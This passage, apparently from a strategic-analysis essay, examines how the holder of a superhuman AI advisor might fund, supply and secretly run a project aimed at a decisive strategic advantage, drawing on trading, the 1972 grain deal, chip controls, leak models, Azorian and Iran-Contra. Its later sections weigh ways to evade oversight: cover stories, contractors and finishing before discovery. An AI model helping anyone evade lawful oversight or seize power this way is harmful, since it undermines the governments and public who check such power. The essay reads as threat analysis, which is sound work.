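The trader should keep buying until the price has risen by the full 1%, when the next share would earn nothing. That happens when Q = V × (e/s)², which is a quarter of the day's trading, or $250 million. The trader has then paid 0.67% extra on average, which leaves a profit of 0.33%, or about $0.83 million.

Putting the best order back into the formula gives a profit of V × e³/(3s²). Profit therefore grows with the cube of the edge, and a forecast that is twice as good earns eight times as much:

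| Edge | Best order by the formula | Profit | Profit if the order stops at 10% of a day's trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $62.5 million | $0.10 million | $0.10 million |
| 1% | $250 million | $0.83 million | $0.58 million |
| 2% | $1 billion | $6.7 million | $1.6 million |
| 5% | $6.25 billion | $104 million | $4.6 million |

The bottom row can't be right, since it requires an order six times the day's entire trading volume. According to Bouchaud and his colleagues, researchers typically observe the law only up to about 10% of daily volume, so it may not hold even for the $250 million order. For a trader who stops at 10%, profit eventually grows only about as fast as the edge. Under the cube rule, seven eighths of the profit disappears if other people get good AI forecasters and their trading halves the edge.

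The example also overstates the profit because it ignores the cost of selling. If the trader has to sell at the end, and selling moves the price as much as buying did, the most profitable order falls to $62.5 million and the profit to $0.21 million. The trader needs capital too. Even without selling costs, someone who starts with $1 million, finds one trade like this every day and reinvests everything would take about three years to afford the $250 million order. After that, the profit from each trade stops growing.

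The best way around the limit is to trade in many markets at once. Human traders specialise, but an advisor could study every share, currency and commodity in the world. With a hundred forecasts of 1% price moves on each of 250 trading days, the example gives about $21 billion a year, more than Operation Warp Speed's 2020 budget. That would take $25 billion of capital and a hundred largely independent forecasts each day, which would be hard to find because share prices tend to move together.

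### The Medallion fund

The closest thing to such a trader is Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) gives its average return from 1988 to 2018 as 66% a year before fees and 39% after them. Its edge on each trade was tiny. Robert Mercer, who later helped run the company, reportedly said the fund was right 50.75% of the time.

At a steady 66% a year, $1 million would grow to almost $7 trillion in 31 years, but Renaissance pays out profits to keep its Medallion fund at around $10 billion. It stopped taking outsiders' money in 1993 and later bought out the remaining outside investors. The company concluded that a larger fund would move prices too much and earn less on each dollar. It offers outsiders other funds that trade more slowly and can hold more money, but these have done much worse. In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while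 the best-known of the outsiders' funds lost about a fifth.

A 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, which is a reasonable first guess at what an excellent short-term forecaster can earn from the markets. A superhuman advisor should earn more, especially if it can forecast months ahead. An income of $6.6 billion a year would pay for almost any project that a small team could run, but the American armed forces spend roughly that much in two or three days, so trading alone is unlikely to let anyone outspend a large state.

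### The Soviet grain purchases of 1972

A government can buy physical goods on a far larger scale, and in 1972 the Soviet Union did so before the market understood what was happening. Its harvest was poor, and it wanted more grain to feed livestock. In July and August it bought about 440 million bushels of American wheat for about $700 million, according to Luttrell (1973), in *The Russian Wheat Deal Hindsight vs. Foresight*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. This was equal to 30% of an average American harvest. (GAO's *Long-Term Bilateral Grain Agreements* has a smaller figure, 9.5 million tonnes, or about 350 million bushels, along with 3.7 million tonnes of corn.)

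The Soviet Union paid an average of about $1.59 a bushel. A purchase this large should have pushed the price up well before it was complete, but the Soviets still paid so little for two main reasons.

Secrecy helped the Soviet buyers, who dealt separately with competing grain companies. Many farmers sold their wheat cheaply because they didn't know how high demand was. The Washington Star reported that the US Department of Agriculture made this worse by suppressing two reports on Soviet crop failures. The newspaper said the news came out in August, after a trade publication received strange telephone calls from a man who was never identified. He called himself "John Smith" and said he belonged to a British intelligence unit.

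The other reason was an American subsidy. The government wanted to get rid of surplus wheat, so it paid exporters the difference between the domestic price and a lower target price for foreign buyers. Because it kept the target low for several weeks after the Soviet purchases began, American taxpayers, not the Soviet Union, covered the rise in domestic prices during that time. Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting* says officials were unaware of how much the Soviet Union was buying, so they could hardly have adjusted the subsidy to account for it. The United States also lent the Soviet Union some of the money. The CIA's *Some Aspects of Recent Soviet Grain Purchases* forecast that American credits would cover up to $500 million of the bill, and that gold sales and perhaps loans would cover the other $1 billion or so.

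The Soviet Union largely avoided the cost of market impact because another government was paying for it. An ordinary buyer can't count on such a subsidy, although an advisor might be good at finding badly designed ones.

Prices then rose dramatically:

| | 15 August 1972 | 15 August 1973 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, per bushel | $1.51 | $4.45 | 195% |
| Corn, per bushel | $1.15 | $2.68 | 133% |
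| Soybeans, per bushel | $3.36 | $8.99 | 168% |

The same 440 million bushels would have cost nearly $2 billion in August 1973. But the purchases caused only part of the rise. Luttrell also blames bad weather in other countries, a collapse in Peru's output of fish meal (an animal feed), changes in exchange rates and rapid growth in the American money supply. Traders who already knew about some of the Soviet purchases didn't expect prices to rise much. On 15 August 1972, wheat for delivery the following May sold for $1.85 a bushel in Chicago, and by May the price was $2.71. Anyone whose advisor foresaw the bad weather and the fish meal collapse could have made 46%, before allowing for market impact, by buying wheat futures instead of grain.

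The Soviet Union could not easily buy this way again. The United States ended the wheat export subsidy in late September, less than three months after the buying began. Congress then required exporters to report their foreign sales, according to the encyclopedia entry *1973 United States–Soviet Union wheat deal*. In 1975 the two countries made an agreement to steady Soviet purchases and make them less secret. But the Soviet Union kept the cheap wheat it had already bought, so a holder who needs only one large purchase may not care about rules that arrive afterwards.

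### Scarce goods and sole suppliers

The Soviet Union could buy so much at once because the United States had 865 million bushels of wheat left over from earlier harvests. Many things an advanced project needs have no such reserve.

When a buyer wants a large share of something, we can estimate how much the price will rise from how other customers and producers respond. Suppose the buyer wants an extra 10% of the world's yearly output. If every 1% rise in price makes other customers buy 0.3% less and producers make 0.2% more, the price has to rise by about 20%, because 10/(0.3 + 0.2) = 20. If producers can't make any more that year, it has to rise by about 33%. A team that needs a hundredth of a percent of the world's copper won't noticeably raise the price. The CIA likewise needed only enough Soviet titanium for a few aircraft, which was not a large share of the supply.

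Producers of complicated machines often make customers wait instead of raising prices. GE Vernova is one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines. It expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, or four years' output at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026. A new buyer with plenty of money could try to buy another customer's place in the queue, or use smaller or second-hand turbines. An advisor could help by redesigning a power station around whatever is available. But sometimes a buyer can get a machine sooner only if somebody with authority takes it from another customer, as the managers of the U-2 found with its engines.

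The most extreme case is ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. It sold 44 of them in 2024. A buyer couldn't stay secret among so few customers, and a government that wants to stop a sale has only one company to watch. ASML has never delivered one of these machines to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it.

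A sole supplier is also well placed to exploit a dependent buyer, as Williamson feared. Economists call this hold-up. Suppose a project will be worth $100 million when it is finished. The team has to spend $60 million on other things and then needs one special part, which costs its only possible supplier $10 million to make. If the two sides always split the remaining gain equally, the team's result depends on when they settle the price:

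| | Before the team spends the $60 million | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gain left to split | $30 million | $90 million |
| Price of the part | $25 million | $55 million |
| Team's result | $15 million profit | $15 million loss |

The team can protect itself by signing a contract first, but a supplier may still threaten to break it. In 1966 Loral, which was making radar sets for the US Navy, depended on Austin Instrument for some of the gears. Austin stopped delivering them and demanded higher prices, along with all the gear work for a second Navy contract. Loral asked ten other manufacturers for help, found that none could deliver in time, and gave in. New York's highest court ruled in 1971 that Austin had used economic duress and that Loral could recover the extra money, but a remedy that takes five years wouldn't help a team in a race with rivals.

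Standard parts avoid most of this trouble, as they did for the IBM PC, but they make the product easier to copy. Where standard parts won't work, the best protection is a second supplier, even an expensive one. An advisor could help a mediocre firm learn to make the part, which would weaken the sole supplier's bargaining position even before the new firm delivered anything.

### Renting chips that China could not buy

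Governments can react even when prices don't. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies legally got around this by renting time on Nvidia's chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. The controls covered shipping a chip but not using it remotely (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). According to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), Chinese firms came to dominate the region's rental market.

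American officials closed the gap in stages. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that they needed a licence for advanced chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies, even outside China. By the end of August, the government was also considering limits on remote use (Wang, 2026, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*). BIS filed the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

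The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, while training a leading model takes many thousands.

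The rule's drafters evidently anticipated workarounds. The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that work together, so splitting a large job between linked buildings doesn't help. It also applies when an operator finds Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Existing data centres have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), countries that tolerate evasion could also face penalties.

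Sellers reacted within days. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia had told partners in the region it was temporarily suspending shipments. Data centres that had relied on Chinese customers started looking for American ones. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November.

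Lower prices help any holder the rule doesn't affect. At $7.19 an hour each, 10,000 of these chips still cost about $630 million a year, roughly the profit from 750 trades like the $250 million one above.

The effect on Chinese labs looks serious, though the evidence comes from unnamed sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects to need a year or more for a major release, instead of its usual six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the rule could delay the release until 2027 or later.

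Part of Z.AI's delay came from sellers rather than the government. Chinese labs had been training their models on answers from stronger American models, a technique called distillation, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing it. Anyone who buys answers from another company's AI depends on that company in the same way, and the company can change what it sells without approval from a court or parliament.

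Z.AI has also tried to get by with fewer chips. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like a model three or four times as large. A superhuman advisor would presumably be very good at finding such efficiencies, so a chip shortage should hurt its holder less than it hurts Z.AI.

The Chinese labs had about four years between the first American chip controls and the rental rule, long enough to finish many projects. But much of that delay came from American indecision. The Biden administration issued a broader worldwide rule in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. Renting was also an ordinary business that earned money for Nvidia and for data centres in friendly countries. A buyer that appeared to be seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have fewer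 people arguing on its behalf.

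## How long a small project can stay secret and lawful

A buyer with few defenders has a good reason to hide what its purchases are for. Small teams, contractors and open markets help the holder of an advisor avoid people who could object, but only while those people don't know about the project or can't stop it.

### A model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, made the best-known estimate of how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out by now. He assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If N people keep the secret for t years, the chance of at least one leak is, in the simplest version of the model,

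1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

To find p, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards:

| Secret | People | Years | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
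| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest rate, about 4 in a million per person per year, to be generous to the conspirators. At that rate, a group of 340, the peak staff of Have Blue, has a 0.7% chance of a leak in five years. A group of 130,000, slightly more than the Manhattan Project had at its peak, has a 79% chance in three years.

Grimes's own formula gives the same answer for the small group but only about 70% for the large one. It uses the chance that somebody leaks in a year, which can't exceed 1, when it should use the expected number of leaks. The formula therefore gives even a billion conspirators a 37% chance of keeping their secret for a year.

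Readers soon found a different mistake, which they discussed in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). For groups that shrink as their members die, the paper's graphs showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling, although a secret that has come out can't become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time. The results for groups of constant size did not change, including the limit of about 2,500 people for keeping the chance of exposure within five years to 5% or less.

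The leak rate is a bigger problem than the algebra. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of the people who knew. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the agency's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew, the rate would be a hundred times as high, and our group of 340 would have about an even chance of a leak in five years. At the FBI's rate, the chance would be about a third.

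The other main error makes the rate too high, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Grimes admits this possible bias but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. I can't be sure they do, with only three cases and such rough numbers. The model is still useful for comparing a small group with a large one, but I would not plan a project around the 0.7%.

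Hagen also disputes that one leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, and two agency employees raised similar concerns. Little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. A leak can also do damage without becoming public. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the Manhattan Project's bomb designs to the Soviet Union while most Americans had never heard of the project. A holder racing a rival has to worry most about this kind of leak.

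### Discovery from outside

Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders. They can notice a project that buys equipment, constructs buildings and uses electricity, even if everyone involved keeps quiet. Ten thousand of the newest AI chips draw well over 10 megawatts, roughly the average use of 10,000 American homes, and the power company will ask who is paying. Silence can also reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

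Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering a project each year. The chance that they discover it within five years is then 41%, whether 20 people know the secret or 340. Keeping the team small does little to reduce this risk unless the team also buys and builds less. An advisor could help by finding a design that needs fewer conspicuous purchases, but a rival with a good AI could search shipping records and satellite photographs much more thoroughly than people can.

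### Project Azorian

The CIA once hid a very large purchase by giving the public a false reason for it. In 1968 a Soviet submarine, K-129, sank with its entire crew about 1,800 miles northwest of Hawaii. The Soviet navy couldn't find it, but the United States found it at a depth of 16,500 feet. The CIA's *Project AZORIAN* describes the task as lifting a 1,750-ton section of the wreck in total secrecy. According to *The Glomar Explorer* (2012), a review in the agency's journal, nobody had salvaged a ship from deeper than 245 feet.

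The plan needed a ship with a claw that could reach the seabed, and the ship would be too big to hide. So the CIA had contractors build it in the open as the Hughes Glomar Explorer, supposedly to mine minerals from the ocean floor. The industrialist Howard Hughes lent his name to the cover story. He was rich, eccentric and famously secretive, so people were not surprised that he wanted to try deep-sea mining or that he wouldn't discuss it. The Black Vault's *Project Azorian* puts the cost at about $800 million, though there are lower estimates.

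The cover story worked. Invention & Technology's *Top Secret* reports that it attracted worldwide attention, and that Soviet ships closely watched the lift in the summer of 1974 without realising what was going on. Much of the submarine broke away during the lift, but the crew recovered the forward section and buried six Soviet sailors at sea. Fox News' *U.S. Owns Up to Secret Hunt for Sunken Soviet Sub* calls the haul "of questionable value", and the CIA has never fully explained what it recovered.

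A burglary exposed Project AZORIAN. According to CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, thieves broke into the offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation in June 1974, just before the ship sailed, and took a document that linked Hughes to the CIA and the ship. The CIA asked the FBI for help, and the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police. The search drew attention, and by autumn reporters had heard rumours. William Colby, the director of the CIA, personally asked them not to publish, and for a while they agreed. The Los Angeles Times broke the story on 7 February 1975, and the CIA abandoned its plan for a second voyage to recover the lost section.

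Grimes's model does not cover thieves who did not know what they were stealing. An advisor might have warned Summa not to keep the document in that office, or told the CIA that a large police search would make matters worse. But the secret had lasted long enough for one attempt, and if the claw had held, the exposure would have harmed the CIA much less.

### Iran-Contra

In the 1980s, a few White House National Security Council staff used contractors to get round Congress. President Reagan supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, but in October 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and other intelligence bodies from funding their military operations. Reagan still wanted his staff to keep the contras alive "body and soul", according to *Iran/contra*, part of Independent Counsel Lawrence Walsh's final report. The job went to Oliver North, a lieutenant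 colonel on the council's staff.

North turned to Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general. Secord and his business partner, Albert Hakim, ran a group of companies known as the Enterprise, which bought weapons on the international market and flew them to the contras. By mid-1986 its supply operation had 25 salaried employees, a few aircraft and a secret airstrip in Costa Rica.

The same people were also selling American missiles to Iran, despite an embargo, hoping that Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. The Office of Independent Counsel's *The Enterprise and Its Finances* traces more than $47.6 million into the Enterprise's Swiss accounts. In 1986 the Enterprise received $30.3 million for missiles that belonged to the US government, and paid the government only $12.2 million. It spent $17.6 million on the contras.

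The contra operation achieved its main aim, since the rebels were still fighting when Congress released $100 million for them on 17 October 1986. The sales to Iran did much worse. Three hostages came home, but kidnappers seized two more Americans in September 1986.

North's group did not keep its secret well. By August 1985, newspapers were reporting that he advised the contras and helped to supply them. When Congress asked about it, Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, replied with a series of false letters. A year later North lied in person to members of the House intelligence committee, and they dropped the matter. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, even a group of 1,000 people would have had less than a 1% chance of a leak in two years. One case proves little, especially one we know about because it came out, but it suggests that this rate is too low for a political secret with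 many enemies. The case also supports Hagen's point, because the operation continued through more than a year of accurate press reports.

Outsiders finally exposed the operation. In August and September 1986 the Enterprise sped up its deliveries and made some in daylight. The extra flights revealed its routes, and the Nicaraguan army moved radar and anti-aircraft guns into the area. On 5 October the army shot down a cargo plane. The only survivor, Eugene Hasenfus, said he worked for the CIA, and soldiers found scores of documents in the wreckage. On 3 November a Lebanese publication reported the missile sales. On 25 November the attorney general, Edwin Meese, announced that some of the money from Iran had gone to the contras.

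Few of the people responsible were punished severely. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary*, McFarlane pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress. Juries convicted North and his later boss, John Poindexter, but appeals courts overturned both verdicts because testimony the two men had given Congress under immunity might have influenced the trials. President George H. W. Bush pardoned several other officials in 1992.

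The changes in the law lasted longer. *Covert Action* (Best, 2011) describes how Reagan's 1987 directive required written approval for covert actions and banned retroactive approval. A later president could have cancelled it without Congress. Congress passed a stricter bill in 1990, but Bush vetoed it, partly because it would have counted a request to a foreign government or private citizen as a covert action. He signed a version without that clause in 1991.

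The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* currently requires the president to sign a written "finding" that a covert action is necessary. The finding must state whether outside parties will pay for the action or take a significant part in it, and it cannot authorise anything that breaks a law. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before the action begins, but in exceptional cases can at first tell only the leaders of Congress and of those committees.

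### Exemption and evasion

Azorian and Iran-Contra both relied on contractors, secrecy and false explanations. But the president had approved the CIA's plan to recover the submarine, while Congress had forbidden much of what North did. A team is exempt from a rule if someone with the power to waive it has done so, but a team that evades a rule without a waiver has to hide from the people who enforce it.

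Exempt teams can be very secret. According to Fein, the CIA told only a handful of members of Congress about its covert work before 1974, and it developed the U-2 with Lockheed without any breach of secrecy. Whether a project is lawful depends more on the sponsor's authority than on how many people know about it. Reagan could order his own staff to help the contras, but he could not waive an act of Congress. In December 1985 he signed a finding meant to retroactively approve the CIA's part in a missile shipment. Poindexter destroyed the finding a year later because he thought it would embarrass the president.

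Courts give exempt projects a good deal of protection. Gizmodo recounts that when somebody requested documents about the Glomar Explorer, the CIA replied that it could "neither confirm or deny" any connection with the ship. American courts have since accepted many such replies. An exempt team can also enforce its contracts in court. Courts generally refuse to enforce a contract to do something illegal, so a contractor who cheats a team that is evading the law has little to fear.

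Secord and Hakim took advantage of this. They bought arms from a Portuguese firm called Defex, then set up a shell company called Defex S.A. so that their own profits would look like payments to the supplier. The contras could hardly sue them, and North had no auditors to check their accounts. They and their partners took about $4.6 million from the contra arms sales.

Banks have to obey the governments that license them. In 1955, Bissell could post a cheque for the U-2 to Johnson's home because no official was going to ask the bank to stop it. In December 1986, within weeks of the scandal, Switzerland froze 16 of the Enterprise's accounts, which held $7.8 million, at the request of the US Justice Department. The Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Turn Over Iran-Contra Records to U.S* (1987) reports that the Swiss handed over the bank records after a year of court fights. According to the Office of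 Independent Counsel's *U.S. Efforts To Recover the Enterprise Funds*, the money was still frozen when Walsh finished his report.

Suppliers also want to know that a customer is allowed to buy, since they may face charges if it isn't. An exempt team can send an official to reassure them, as the CIA did with its titanium supplier. North's group could not easily do this. In November 1985 it needed a European country's permission to land 80 missiles on their way from Israel to Iran. The country's government asked the American embassy, which knew nothing about the plan and replied that Washington had not authorised it, so the plane had to turn back. A CIA-owned airline eventually delivered 18 missiles, but they were of a type the Iranians didn't want, and no hostages came home. When North later tried to sell the Enterprise's aircraft and airstrip to the CIA, the agency did not want to be "tainted"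 by them.

The difference is not always clear. Powerful friends helped North's group. In a White House memo, *Declassification of Report*, Raul (1987) notes that Poindexter asked Meese to delay investigations of the airline behind the Hasenfus flight. The government also refused to release secret documents that North needed for his defence, so the prosecutor had to drop the main conspiracy charge. A private evader would have no such help. Conversely, people can challenge an exemption in court, as they did with DOGE, although the team may be able to keep working while the judges decide.

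The holder of an advisor is usually safer asking for an exemption, but this means telling a government about the plan and perhaps about the advisor, which the government may then want for itself. Some plans are also beyond what any sponsor can approve. American law forbids covert actions meant to influence the country's own politics, so no presidential finding could authorize the kind of coup that Forethought worries about.

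### Finishing before anyone reacts

A fast project may not need to keep its secret for long. Hagen points out that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, and the contra operation is a good example. Congress released its $100 million to the contras 12 days after the Hasenfus crash, before the full story came out and while officials were still denying that the government had been involved.

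A project can succeed this way if it finishes before others can discover and stop it. An advisor that shortens the work therefore makes secrecy easier. With a 10% yearly risk of discovery, a five-year project has a 59% chance of finishing unnoticed, and a two-year project has an 81% chance. But hurrying can make a project more conspicuous, as it did for the Enterprise. If the two-year project needs so many extra deliveries and workers that its yearly risk rises to 30%, its chance of finishing unnoticed falls to 49%, which is worse than the five-year project's.

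The reply is most plausible when the work is short, looks ordinary from outside, and produces something nobody can take back. A government that has read a rival's messages still knows what they said after the rival changes its codes, and the Soviet Union kept its cheap wheat. Software also fits well, since a few people can write and test it without ordering anything unusual, and an advisor could do most of the work.

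This approach is much less plausible for anything that needs a new factory or a fleet, because construction alone gives others years to notice. It is also weak for a project that has to continue after it becomes public. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, argued that covert action that "goes on for years doesn't generally stay covert", as Best reports. A decisive strategic advantage normally has to last, so its holder would need to be strong enough, on the day the secret came out, to withstand every government that wanted to reverse the result.

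The first stage of a plan can also alert people to the next. After the Azorian story came out, a Soviet naval officer warned, "If you go back there it would mean war," and the CIA left the rest of the submarine on the seabed.
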